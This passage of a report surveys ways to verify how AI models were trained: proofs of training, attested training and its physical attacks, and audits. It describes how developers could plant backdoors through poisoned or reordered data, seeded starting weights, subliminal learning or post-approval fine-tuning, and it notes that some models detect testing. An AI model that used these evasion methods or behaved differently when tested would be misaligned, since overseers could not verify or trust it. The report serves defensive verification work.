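- the example belongs to the committed dataset and is the one that the seed selects for this step
- the prediction and the error follow from the example and the old weight
- the gradient follows from the error and the input
- the new weight follows from the old weight, the gradient and the learning rate

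The next step has to start from the commitment to the new weight, so the developer cannot swap in another model between steps.

Most of the arithmetic in a real network is multiplying large matrices, and a verifier can check a product without repeating the multiplication. Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), and the developer claims that their product C has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 5. Multiplying B by 1 and 5 gives 2 and 16, and multiplying A by 2 and 16 gives 34 and 70. Multiplying C by 1 and 5 also gives 34 and 70, so the claim passes. If the developer had written 7 instead of 6, C would have given 39 instead of 34, and the claim would have failed. Proof systems for training mostly use a related method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2^*n* terms to *n* short rounds of random challenges,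 as Xia, Xu and Wang explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

Other operations, such as the ReLU units that turn negative numbers into zero, do not reduce to adding and multiplying. In *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the developer commits to the size and the sign of each ReLU input separately. An input of −5 has size 5 and sign 0, so the output is 5 × 0 = 0, and the gradient passing back through the unit is also multiplied by 0. An input of +5 has sign 1, so the input and the gradient both pass through unchanged. A single equation containing a random number then checks the input, the output and the gradient together. For more complicated functions, many systems use a table of all valid pairs of inputs and outputs, and the developer proves that each pair it used is in the table.

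### zkDL and Kaizen

Sun and colleagues found that committing to the ReLU values also meant that the proofs for different layers and training steps no longer had to follow the order of the computation, so the developer could stack similar operations and prove them together. Proving *N* stacked matrix multiplications takes one copy of the usual check plus an extra part that grows only with the logarithm of *N*. On a GPU, zkDL proved each update of an 8-layer network with 10 million parameters in less than a second, using batches of 64 small images.

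*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that links training steps by recursion. Each proof shows that the latest step was correct and that a valid proof exists for all the steps before it, so the verifier needs only the last proof. That proof is about 1.6 megabytes, however long the run. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), a survey, contrasts recursion with the traditional approach, in which the total size of the proofs grows with every round of training.

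Kaizen took about 15 minutes per step on a version of VGG-11, an image classifier, that also has about 10 million parameters. Comparing this directly with the other system's one second would be unfair, because VGG-11 applies the same weights at many positions in each image, so it does much more arithmetic per parameter, and Kaizen also has to prove that the previous proof was valid. But at 15 minutes a step, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, for a model thousands of times smaller than a large language model.

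### Proofs for language models

Researchers have applied training proofs to larger models by proving fine-tuning instead of full training. They use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The developer can commit to the fixed weights once and reuse that commitment at every training step.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving per LoRA step on sequences of 2,048 tokens. The system combines the proofs for individual steps into one proof for each pass through the data, then combines those into one for the whole run. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in under 200 milliseconds. The system also enforces quotas on how often training may use each data source, and it can prove that the developer sampled batches correctly without revealing which examples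 they contain. The paper concludes that verifiable fine-tuning is feasible today, but its timings are hard to interpret because, according to Xia and colleagues, it does not report the size of the model.

The clearest results for larger models come from VeriLoRA, which shares an author with Xia and colleagues' comparison. Proving one LoRA step took 122 to 249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens, proving one step took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics chip has.

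At that speed, a 10,000-step fine-tuning run that normally takes about an hour would take 38 days to prove on one chip. If 100 chips each proved different steps, they could finish in about nine hours, which a company might accept for an important model. In Xia and colleagues' tests, checking a VeriLoRA proof took 14–31% as long as producing it, so a verifier checking every step separately would need another 5 to 12 days on one machine. Combining the proofs recursively would avoid most of this checking but require more computation from the developer.

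Much of the computation and memory needed for a proof goes to the intermediate values. The developer has to commit to the inputs, outputs and gradients of every layer, and calculations that a graphics chip normally does with 16-bit numbers may use numbers of about 256 bits in the proof. VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total for a single LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, although the chip can process one layer at a time.

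*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by not proving the training. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, and this time does not depend on how long the model was trained. Although the paper's full title includes "proof of training", the method is closer to South and colleagues' proofs of test scores, except that the developer must commit to the model before seeing the text and so cannot train on it. The proof provides no evidence of which data or procedure produced the weights.

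### A design for frontier training

Proving every operation of a frontier training run would be far too expensive to be practical. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that it would multiply the cost by about 500,000, turning a $100 million run into a $50 trillion one. The paper argues that a different design could verify training on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B while adding about 2–10% to the developer's training costs, and that a deployable proof of concept could be ready within about 36 months.

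The developer would commit to everything but prove only the parts that the verifier selects:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers its dataset, its starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. The verifier commits to a secret random seed.
2. The verifier chooses a random batch from the dataset, and the developer proves that it trained the starting model on that batch as described.
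3. During training, the developer's chips hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step and add the hashes to a public chain. Devices on the network cables between servers hash the traffic passing through them.
4. When training ends, the verifier signs the chain and reveals its seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and values it will check.
5. For each check, the developer loads the saved weights, repeats the computation on its own chips and passes the results to a proof program. The program confirms that they match the published hashes and recalculates the selected values.

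The paper gives an example of a two-layer network split between two servers. The verifier selects one number in the first layer's output. The proof program checks the relevant inputs and weights against their hashes, multiplies and adds them, and compares the result with the committed output. It then applies the ReLU and checks that the result appears at the right place in the message sent to the second server. A developer that invented a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened would fail this last check, because the cable device would have recorded different traffic or none.

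Existing proof systems convert a model to whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one a graphics chip normally performs. In Akgül and colleagues' tests, training in a form suited to proofs worsened the model's perplexity by 2–3%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the chip's rounded arithmetic, but this rules out the shortcut for checking matrix products. An honest developer's product could fail the check because its two sides add numbers in different orders and round differently. The proof program would instead have to recalculate individual entries exactly as the chip did.

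To keep the cost down, the method would recalculate only 4,605 entries from each matrix product. If at least 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be at most 0.99^4,605, or about 10^−20. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one full training step this way would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost $14,000. Checking every entry would take on the order of 100,000 times as much work.

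| Part of the design | Estimated cost, as a share of a $100 million run | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight chips |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | An estimate for software that nobody has yet optimised |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps | Under 0.1% | An estimate based on 81 terabytes |
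| Proving the selected parts | About 0.33% | An estimate that assumes a certain proving speed |

Repeatability causes a much smaller slowdown here than the fivefold one Gensyn measured, partly because the developer only has to repeat the computation on the same type of chip. But the smaller slowdown was measured with a simple way of dividing a model between chips. Large runs often also split individual layers across the chips in a server, and the existing methods for combining those results repeatably reduce communication speed by 64–89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing new software for this step.

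### What the design still needs

The 36-month estimate depends on solving 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation of gradients, in the chip's native arithmetic. Nobody has done this even for a model with a million parameters, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. The verifier also needs devices that can hash network traffic at 400 gigabits a second or more, and a reliable way to match that traffic to the values in the model. The paper makes a good case that earlier estimates of the overhead assumed an inefficient approach, but it is much weaker evidence that a working system will exist by mid-2029.

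The design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. These omissions matter because many leading models are mixtures of experts and developers increasingly depend on reinforcement learning. The paper includes proposals for extending the design to all three cases.

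The sampling also works best against large deviations, and as with the Training Witnesses method, a developer that alters very few steps has a good chance of escaping detection. If a developer trained on twice as much data as it declared, half of its steps would use undeclared data, and seven random checks would catch it with 99% probability. If only ten of 100,000 steps used undeclared data, the same confidence would require tens of thousands of checks.

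The $326,000 estimated for proofs would not cover the strongest guarantee in the paper. That guarantee assumes that the verifier checks parts of 1,000 steps. If a developer altered 1% of the steps, the verifier would then have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of selecting none of the altered ones. The $326,000 covers only ten full steps and about 10,600 narrower checks, with which the verifier could easily select an altered step but not examine the part that was wrong. Proving 1,000 steps in full would cost about $14 million, or 14% of the training budget. A rule that limits only the total amount of computation would require far fewer checks, at an estimated cost of $15,000 to $25,000.

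A mismatch can also occur when the developer is honest. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a run of this size to have between 100 and 1,000 silent hardware errors, in which a chip produces a wrong number without reporting a fault. If the verifier tolerates these errors, a dishonest developer could present a deliberate change as a hardware error.

The verifier still has to trust some hardware. In the strongest version of the design, the verifier owns and installs the devices on the cables. In an easier version for early adopters, the developer's own network cards hash the traffic and sign the results, so the verifier has to trust the cards' manufacturer. Neither version can observe traffic between chips in the same server. The developer must also keep enough saved weights and records to reproduce any step the verifier might select. If the developer cannot open a selected commitment, the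 verifier must count this as a failure, because otherwise the developer could hide an altered step by losing its records.

### Attested training

In attested training, the machine records what it ran and signs the record, so nobody has to prove that the arithmetic was done correctly. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a prototype by the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the security company Mithril. AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers.

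When the server starts, it hashes its firmware, operating system and other critical files, and the TPM stores these hashes, called measurements, in registers. Software can add a measurement to a register but cannot directly overwrite it. For each addition, the TPM replaces the stored value with a hash of the old value and the new measurement. Changing, omitting or reordering any of the software therefore produces a different final value. AICert adds the training code, settings and data in the same way, followed by the weights that training produced. The TPM signs the result with a key that stays inside it.

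The verifier checks the report's signature and compares the recorded values with those expected from the published code and data. If the training program is public, the verifier can read it to confirm that the program saves the weights it trained and not some other file. The signed report connects the released weights to a particular program and dataset without a second training run.

AICert demonstrated this only for fine-tuning, on Microsoft's Azure cloud and with public data, and no outsider had audited it at publication. The signed report supports only the claim that the stated code ran on the stated data. Aguirre and Millet go further and write that a verifier can confirm that the fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors", but they also list detecting poisoned models and data as future work.

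A TPM records which software started but does not isolate the training program while it runs. A TEE does both, and can also keep the data and weights secret. A program in a TEE could download its own training data, which would give the developer less opportunity to swap files before anyone hashes them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that trusted hardware can then certify which website the data came from, though not whether the data is correct.

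NVIDIA introduced TEE support for graphics chips with its H100 and extended the protection to the links between chips in the next generation, Blackwell. Cai and colleagues measured a small slowdown on one H100, which is encouraging, but they tested a model answering queries. Training across thousands of chips involves much more communication, and encrypting that traffic could cause a larger slowdown. Each server also has to check the others' attestations before it accepts their results. Otherwise, a developer could add an unprotected machine that sends altered gradients.

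### Physical access to the machine

The verifier of an attested run trusts the chip's manufacturer to design the TEE properly, protect its signing keys and certify only genuine chips. A manufacturer could issue a false certificate, willingly or on its government's orders. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this makes TEEs a poor basis for international agreements, since only a few companies make suitable chips. They estimate that new hardware designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install.

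The owner of the machine is a more immediate problem. In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs, named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Between them, the attacks allowed someone with access to a server's memory hardware to read or alter protected data on Intel and AMD processors, and to extract the keys that sign attestations. The equipment cost about $1,000 or less. Someone with such a key could sign a report that passes the usual checks for a computation that never ran inside a TEE. The TEE.fail paper showed that stolen keys also undermine attestation for NVIDIA's graphics chips, which depends partly on the processor's TEE.

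Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That is reasonable when the customer is a company renting servers in a guarded data centre, because its main concern is other customers and remote intruders. It is much less reasonable when a verifier suspects a developer that owns the data centre, because a dishonest developer could take its time attacking one of its own servers without anyone outside knowing.

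A verifier can reduce this risk by keeping the machines somewhere the developer cannot open them. AICert ran in Microsoft's data centres, so a developer using it would need Microsoft's help to tamper with the hardware. Inspectors could instead install seals and cameras at the developer's own site. In either case, the strength of the attestation depends on the physical security of the site.

### Choosing between proofs and hardware

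| | Proof of every step | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design | Attested training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 1,000 times the plain step for LoRA fine-tuning | An estimated 2–10% of training costs, or more with extensive checks | Under 3% for a busy model on one chip; large training runs may cost more |
| Scale demonstrated | Single LoRA steps on a model of 13 billion parameters | Repeatable training of a 7-billion-parameter model, without the proofs | Fine-tuning, in Aguirre and Millet's prototype |
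| What the verifier learns | Commitments and a proof | Hashes, a proof, and roughly how large the model is | Hashes and a signed report |
| What the verifier trusts | The mathematics and the proof software | The same, plus the network devices and the luck of the sample | The chip maker, its keys and whoever guards the machine |

Attestation is more practical for a company that fine-tunes a model in a rented data centre, because it adds little computation and the company does not control the hardware. Proofs are more attractive for small models and for disputes between parties that would not trust the same chip maker. Bugs in the proof software could still let a false claim through, but both sides can examine it, whereas few outsiders can inspect a finished chip.

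A verifier could also combine secure hardware with cryptographic proofs. Akgül and colleagues suggest using the hardware to control access to the data and enforce the settings, and the proofs to check the numerical updates. If the verifier also chose random steps from an attested run and demanded a proof of each, a developer with a stolen signing key could no longer invent the whole run, but it might still alter a few steps without being detected.

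## What a correct proof of training leaves unproved

Even if researchers solve the remaining problems and a developer gives a correct proof that *W* = Train(*D*, *W*₀, *r*), the verifier learns only how the dataset, the starting weights, the random seed and the finished model are related. It still doesn't know whether the dataset contains poisoned data, why the developer used that seed, where the starting weights came from, or what the developer did to the model afterwards.

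A proof of training does not show that the training data is trustworthy, and the designers of such proofs acknowledge this. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, present ZkAudit, a system for proving the training of small models and then auditing them, and write that it "does not protect against data poisoning attacks". Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, assume that the training data is authenticated. They exclude attacks in which the provider "can freely choose or forge the committed dataset", and say that earlier work on proofs of training makes the same assumption. This is a sensible way to divide the problem, but a verifier who distrusts the developer is worried that the developer has poisoned or forged the data.

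### Poison in the declared data

For example, a developer could write 250 poisoned documents, which was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and mix them into a training set of 10 million. It could then commit to the whole set, train on it exactly as declared, and release the model.

The signature, inference check, replay and training proof all pass because the developer trained on exactly the data it declared and the provider runs the resulting weights.

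A reviewer who can read the data has some chance of finding the poison. If they read 10,000 documents at random, the probability of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones is 1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000)^10,000, or about 22%. At a minute per document, this takes about four weeks of full-time work. To reach 95%, they would have to read about 119,000 documents, which is roughly a year's work. If the reviewer recognises only half of the poisoned documents they read, the chance of finding any among the first 10,000 falls to 12%.

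Suppose the developer commits only to the other 9,999,750 documents and secretly trains on the poisoned ones too. The reviewer could read the entire declared dataset and find nothing. But the developer can't produce a valid proof, because the declared data alone did not produce these weights, and a replay will usually fail if it includes an altered step.

A proof of every training step is useful even though it does not show whether the data is poisoned. A developer that uses poisoned data has to declare it, and the commitment then prevents the developer from quietly removing it before a later search.

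### ZkAudit's two stages

Most companies will not let outsiders read their training data. ZkAudit offers a way to ask questions about it without seeing it. In the first stage, the developer proves the training:

1. It publishes a commitment to each training example, with the commitments sorted in a fixed order.
2. It uses a public source of random numbers to decide the order in which the model will see the examples.
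3. It trains the model, starting from random weights or a public pre-trained model, and proves each step.
4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

In the second stage, a verifier sends an audit function, a program that takes the data and weights as inputs. The developer runs it privately, then publishes the output with a proof that the program ran on the same data and weights as in the first stage. The verifier learns nothing about the data or weights beyond the output.

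Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried a copyright audit that checked whether any of the 1,020 flower photographs in a training set resembled a rights holder's picture. It cost $108, or about ten cents per photograph. Another audit estimated a film's true rank in a recommendation system, so that a user could tell whether the company was suppressing it. That audit cost 42 cents for an estimate accurate to within five percentage points.

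A verifier could use the same method to look for poison, by searching the committed data for suspicious phrases or running a classifier on every document. At ten cents each, 10 million documents would cost about $1 million, although the price for text could be very different. Deciding what the function should look for is harder. If the verifier publishes it before the developer commits to the data, the developer can rewrite the poison until it passes, so the verifier should choose the function afterwards. The developer can also refuse to run it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expect a company to refuse a function that outputs its data, and a long series of narrower questions could also reveal much of that data.

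The audit also starts from data that is ready for the model to read. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that a complete audit needs separate evidence that the original data is valid and that the developer processed it correctly. They suggest also proving the database queries and the processing. Those proofs would show that the developer took the right entries from a database, but someone would still have to attest that the entries themselves are valid.

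An audit function can also test the weights for signs that something went wrong in training. Tan, Gascón and colleagues propose a test called directional sharpness. It changes the finished weights in a series of small steps, each calculated from a random batch of training examples, and records how sensitive the model's error is to further small changes. This sensitivity should stay fairly steady in a sound model, and large fluctuations suggest the model has learned something that generalises badly. According to the paper, the test flagged backdoored models that had looked normal on accuracy tests. For one image classifier, proving the measurement took 89 minutes, while proving the whole training run would have taken an estimated 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years.

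That is a large saving, but Tan, Gascón and colleagues do not claim that the measure catches every backdoor. If a trigger looks like nothing in the ordinary data, the model's behaviour on that data may not reveal the backdoor. They write that universal detection can be impossible without further assumptions. The measure also still depends on the committed data being authentic.

### Data held by an independent trust

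Someone other than the developer could choose the training data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposed a public data trust, run by a board of trustees, that would collect web text and license it to AI companies. The main aim was to give the public a say in AI development and a share of the revenue, but the trust would also document its data and screen it for poisoning. A developer that used only the trust's data could not add its 250 documents directly. It would have to post them on the web, as an outsider would, and hope the trust collected them.

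The trust would also have to check that developers used its data and nothing else. Chan and colleagues suggest that it could, in effect, poison its own data by planting secret pairs of inputs and responses, then query the finished model to see whether it had learned them. A developer could pass this test by training on the trust's data as well as its own, so the trust would also replay parts of the training record. A valid proof of training on the trust's published commitment would be stronger evidence than either check.

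A trust requires people to rely on the trustees instead of the developer. Companies might lobby or corrupt the trustees, and a government that funds the trust might press it to leave out inconvenient facts. Chan and colleagues suggest rules on conflicts of interest, regular outside oversight and funding from the trust's own royalties. But an insider at the trust could poison every model trained on its data, more than an insider at any one developer could. The trust would also be expensive to run and would lose influence as developers relied more on text written by models.

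### The order of the examples

A developer can plant a backdoor using only genuine examples by choosing how to batch and order them. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2021) showed this in small image classifiers. The attack works for the same reason data forging does: different batches can have nearly the same average effect on the weights.

Suppose a poisoned batch would change two weights by +3 and −1. One genuine image would change them by +5 and +1, and another by +1 and −3. These changes average +3 and −1, so training on the two genuine images together has the same effect as training on the poison. A real model has far too many weights for an exact match, so Shumailov and colleagues sampled groups of genuine images at random and kept those whose effect was closest to the poison's.

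An attacker who could see the model during training got it to respond to the trigger 91% of the time, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoning with altered images. An attacker who could only train a substitute model alongside it succeeded 68% of the time. These results varied by 13 and 19 percentage points respectively. The experiments do not show that the attack would work on a large language model. If it did, a search of the training data would find no poisoned examples, and the training proof would still be valid.

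The remedy is to prevent the developer from choosing the order of the documents. Choi and colleagues calculate the random seed from the hashes of all the documents, so changing a single bit in one document reshuffles them all. They also let the developer add a 32-bit number of its choice, so that it can run several experiments on the same data, but this gives it about 4.3 billion orders to choose from. In a random order, about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents would fall in the last tenth of the run, where there is little later training to weaken their effect. A developer that tried every number could expect to find an order with about 60 there, without training any models.

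Without a public source of randomness, ZkAudit has a similar weakness. It derives the order from the top hash of the dataset, so a developer that dislikes the order can get a new one by changing a comma in the data. Using public randomness is safer, provided that the random numbers appear only after the developer has committed to its data.

A random order also interferes with legitimate training methods. The Olmo 3 developers put material heavy on mathematics and code near the end of pre-training. A public seed could set the order of documents within each stage, but the developer would still decide which documents belong to the last stage. Reinforcement learning has no finished dataset to shuffle, because the model produces much of the data as it learns. Choi and colleagues say their method does not apply there.

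### The random seed and the starting weights

The random seed usually also determines the starting weights, and for some kinds of network a developer can hide a backdoor in those weights and still prove that it followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues list three ways to prevent this. The verifier can supply the random numbers, the developer can prove that it drew them properly, or a group of servers can generate them jointly, as long as at least one server is honest. Two parties can also generate them jointly if each picks a secret number, publishes a commitment to it, and reveals it only after seeing the other's commitment. If the developer picks 7 and the verifier picks 8, they add the numbers and use the last digit of the sum, 5. Neither can steer the result, because each commits to a number before learning the other's.

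If the developer refuses to reveal its number, the verifier must count that as a failure. Otherwise, the developer could keep restarting until it got a seed it liked. The developer must also commit to its data before the draw. Choi and colleagues warn that a developer that knows the weights in advance can construct examples that push them in a direction it chooses. They know of no way to construct examples that would do this regardless of the weights.

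Fair random numbers solve the problem only when the developer's job is to run an agreed computation. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that it is considerably harder to protect a customer who also relies on the developer's expertise. Such a developer chooses the data, architecture and training method, and a jointly drawn seed doesn't limit those choices.

Many models start from existing weights rather than random ones. ZkAudit lets a developer start from a public pre-trained model, but a proof of fine-tuning doesn't show that the pre-trained model is free of backdoors.

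A developer could close this gap by linking its proofs. The first would start from jointly drawn random numbers and end with a commitment to the pre-trained weights. Each later proof, such as the one for fine-tuning, would have to start from the commitment that ended the previous proof. This would stop what Choi and colleagues call a gluing attack, in which a developer reports the beginning of one training run and the end of another, and hides the data used earlier in the second run. When they simulated this with GPT-2, an older language model, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data reported before it. With linked proofs, the verifier wouldn't need to look for such signs, because the commitments at the join would not match.

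Nobody has yet proved the full pre-training of a large language model, so any chain of training proofs currently ends at a base model that somebody has to trust. A company that builds on another developer's open model would also need that developer to supply the earlier proofs. For older models this may be impossible, because the developer may not have kept the training records.

### Data written by another model

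Even a complete chain of weights can fail to show another model's influence if that model wrote some of the training data. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated an odd form of this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the basic experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the answers made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tune a "student" model on them. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

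A person reviewing the student's training data would see only lists of numbers. A developer could truthfully declare that a model had generated them, leave out the instruction, and prove every step of the student's training.

How much this matters depends on when the effect occurs, which researchers disagree about. Cloud and colleagues found it when the teacher and student started from the same weights, but not when each started from its own random weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this by comparing the teacher to a random network. The preference changes the numbers in ways that depend on accidents of the teacher's internal structure, and only a student with nearly the same structure can recover the preference from those changes. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found that preferences for cats, dogs or tigers did not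 transfer in either direction between OLMo and Qwen, two separately trained model families.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It depended on the size of the LoRA matrices and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction given before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13% without one. The original model mentioned them about 9% of the time.

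This month Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) reported in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that subliminal learning requires neither shared starting weights nor LoRA. They trained many student models on number lists from teacher models with a favourite animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no favourite. The table shows their results for Pythia, a family of small open models.

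| Teacher and student | Students that favoured the animal more than every control | Typical gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect is much weaker when the models are unrelated, but it doesn't disappear. The largest gain in the last group was 61 points. These models had only 160 million parameters, so the results may not carry over to large ones. A fondness for an animal is also much simpler than a backdoor with a secret trigger.

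A developer that uses generated data can choose a teacher from an unrelated model family. It might also shuffle the numbers or paraphrase the text, which largely removed the effect in earlier studies. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn independently at the same overall frequencies, the Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the original preference. Students in a different model family acquired only 5–36%.

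A verifier could instead require the developer to commit to the teacher's weights and instructions and prove that this teacher generated the data. For some training methods, the proof would have to cover more than the text. Tang and colleagues also had students continue ordinary documents and learn from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each next token. The teacher's preference still passed to the students even though the teacher wrote none of the training text, so a commitment to the documents alone would leave out the source of the preference.

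Once a verifier has identified the teacher, they may also need to know how it was trained, because testing it may not show what it passes on. Tang and colleagues trained several teachers on documents that stated a preference for bears, varying where in the document the statements appeared. Teachers trained with the statements at the start were about as biased as those trained with them at the end, but passed on much less of the preference. They conclude that understanding what a teacher passes on requires examining its training data too, which a verifier usually can't do for a closed commercial model.

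### Further training after the certificate

A proof of training certifies one particular set of weights. Chan and colleagues describe a loophole in which a developer trains a model on approved data, obtains approval, secretly trains it further on other data, and deploys the second version. A dishonest developer might find this easier than hiding poisoned data in the approved dataset, because the second round of training needs no proof.

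Chan and colleagues suggest giving the hash of the approved weights to the cloud company that will run the model. The company would then refuse to load any other weights. This works if the company is honest and the developer doesn't own the servers. If the developer runs its own hardware, a verifier with a copy of the approved weights can send secret, unusual prompts and compare the probabilities in the answers with those from its copy. If nobody outside the developer has the weights, Chan and colleagues see little a verifier could do. An attestation with each answer could help in that case.

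The certificate and the attestation would both have to cover everything that changes the model's behaviour. A LoRA fine-tune can be stored as a small separate file, so a developer could add one without altering the approved weights. A verifier who checked only the hash of the main weights file would still find a match.

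## Audits and laws that test the developer's statements

When technical proof is missing, people can still supervise a developer's staff, inspect its records and punish false statements. These measures require someone with enough access to notice a lie and enough independence to report it, and the developer often decides who has that access and independence.

### Controls inside the developer

Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* describes how a developer can protect its models from its own staff. To keep an engineer from slipping poisoned examples into a training set, the developer limits who can change the data and requires a colleague to approve each change. It keeps the data on write-once drives, rehashes it periodically, and logs every filter it applies. During training, it stores snapshots of the weights, along with the batches and random seeds. Before release, a separate team confirms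 that the model matches an approved snapshot, and later checks compare the hash of the served weights with the approved hash.

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that some of this is hard. Storing a full snapshot at every training step would take an enormous amount of space, and there is no fixed hash to check against while the weights are changing. Many of the controls also slow researchers down, which gives companies a reason to skip them.

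The filters that remove poisoned data need protection too. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an outsider has to get about 250,000 into the crawl for 250 to survive, but an insider who knows how the filter works can write 250 that pass. Banerjee and Aarne suggest splitting the filter's design among several teams so that few people understand all of it, and planting known malicious samples to see whether the filter still catches them.

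| Control | Effect on an insider | How the company's leaders could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | Needs an accomplice or a careless colleague | Choose both approvers |
| Write-once storage and tamper-evident logs | Cannot quietly restore the clean files afterwards | Keep a second set of records for outsiders |
| Stored snapshots | Leaves evidence for a later investigation | Delete them, or blame a storage fault |
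| Hash checks on served weights | Cannot swap the model after approval | Approve the backdoored model |

Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews. One precedent they cite is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. This resembles a backdoor in reverse, because the trigger turned the good behaviour on. Internal controls did not stop it, and outside researchers exposed it by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

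If a developer sent the latest hash of its logs to an outside party every day, it could no longer rewrite old entries, but it could still write false new ones. Someone outside the company also needs to compare the entries with the work they describe.

### What an outside auditor needs to see

Until recently, most outside evaluators tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, much of the risk depends on the procedures around the model, and some models can detect testing. In the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran, only the team limited to queries failed, which supports the same conclusion.

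Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company's other two conditions are freedom to publish and enough access to see how Anthropic trained its models and how its safeguards work.

An auditor who wants to test provenance claims would need some more specific things:

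- the data before and after filtering, and the code that filtered it
- the snapshots, batch order and random seeds for any segment the auditor chooses to replay
- logs showing what every chip in the cluster was doing, including chips that supposedly had no part in the run
- the hashes of every model in service, with any add-on files and the software around them
- private conversations with the staff who did the work

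Records that somebody else wrote, such as a cloud company's invoices or an electricity bill, are especially useful because they could reveal a large training run that the developer left out of its logs. They would not reveal a fine-tuning job that ran on a few chips for an afternoon, though such a job can be enough to plant a backdoor.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes grading audits by level of assurance, from time-limited reviews to continuous verification meant to withstand deception. The scale would help readers because the word "audit" is currently used for reviews based on very different amounts of evidence. An auditor who reads only documents the developer prepared has to make nearly all the same honesty assumptions as an ordinary customer.

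Two reviews of the same Anthropic risk report differed in how much evidence the reviewers had. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. All three work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators also had extensive non-public data. They agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

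The extra access produced a disagreement, but outsiders cannot easily judge who is right. METR's accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators could disclose this and describe what was missing. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show competitors how to speed up. His concern is fair, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence it cannot see.

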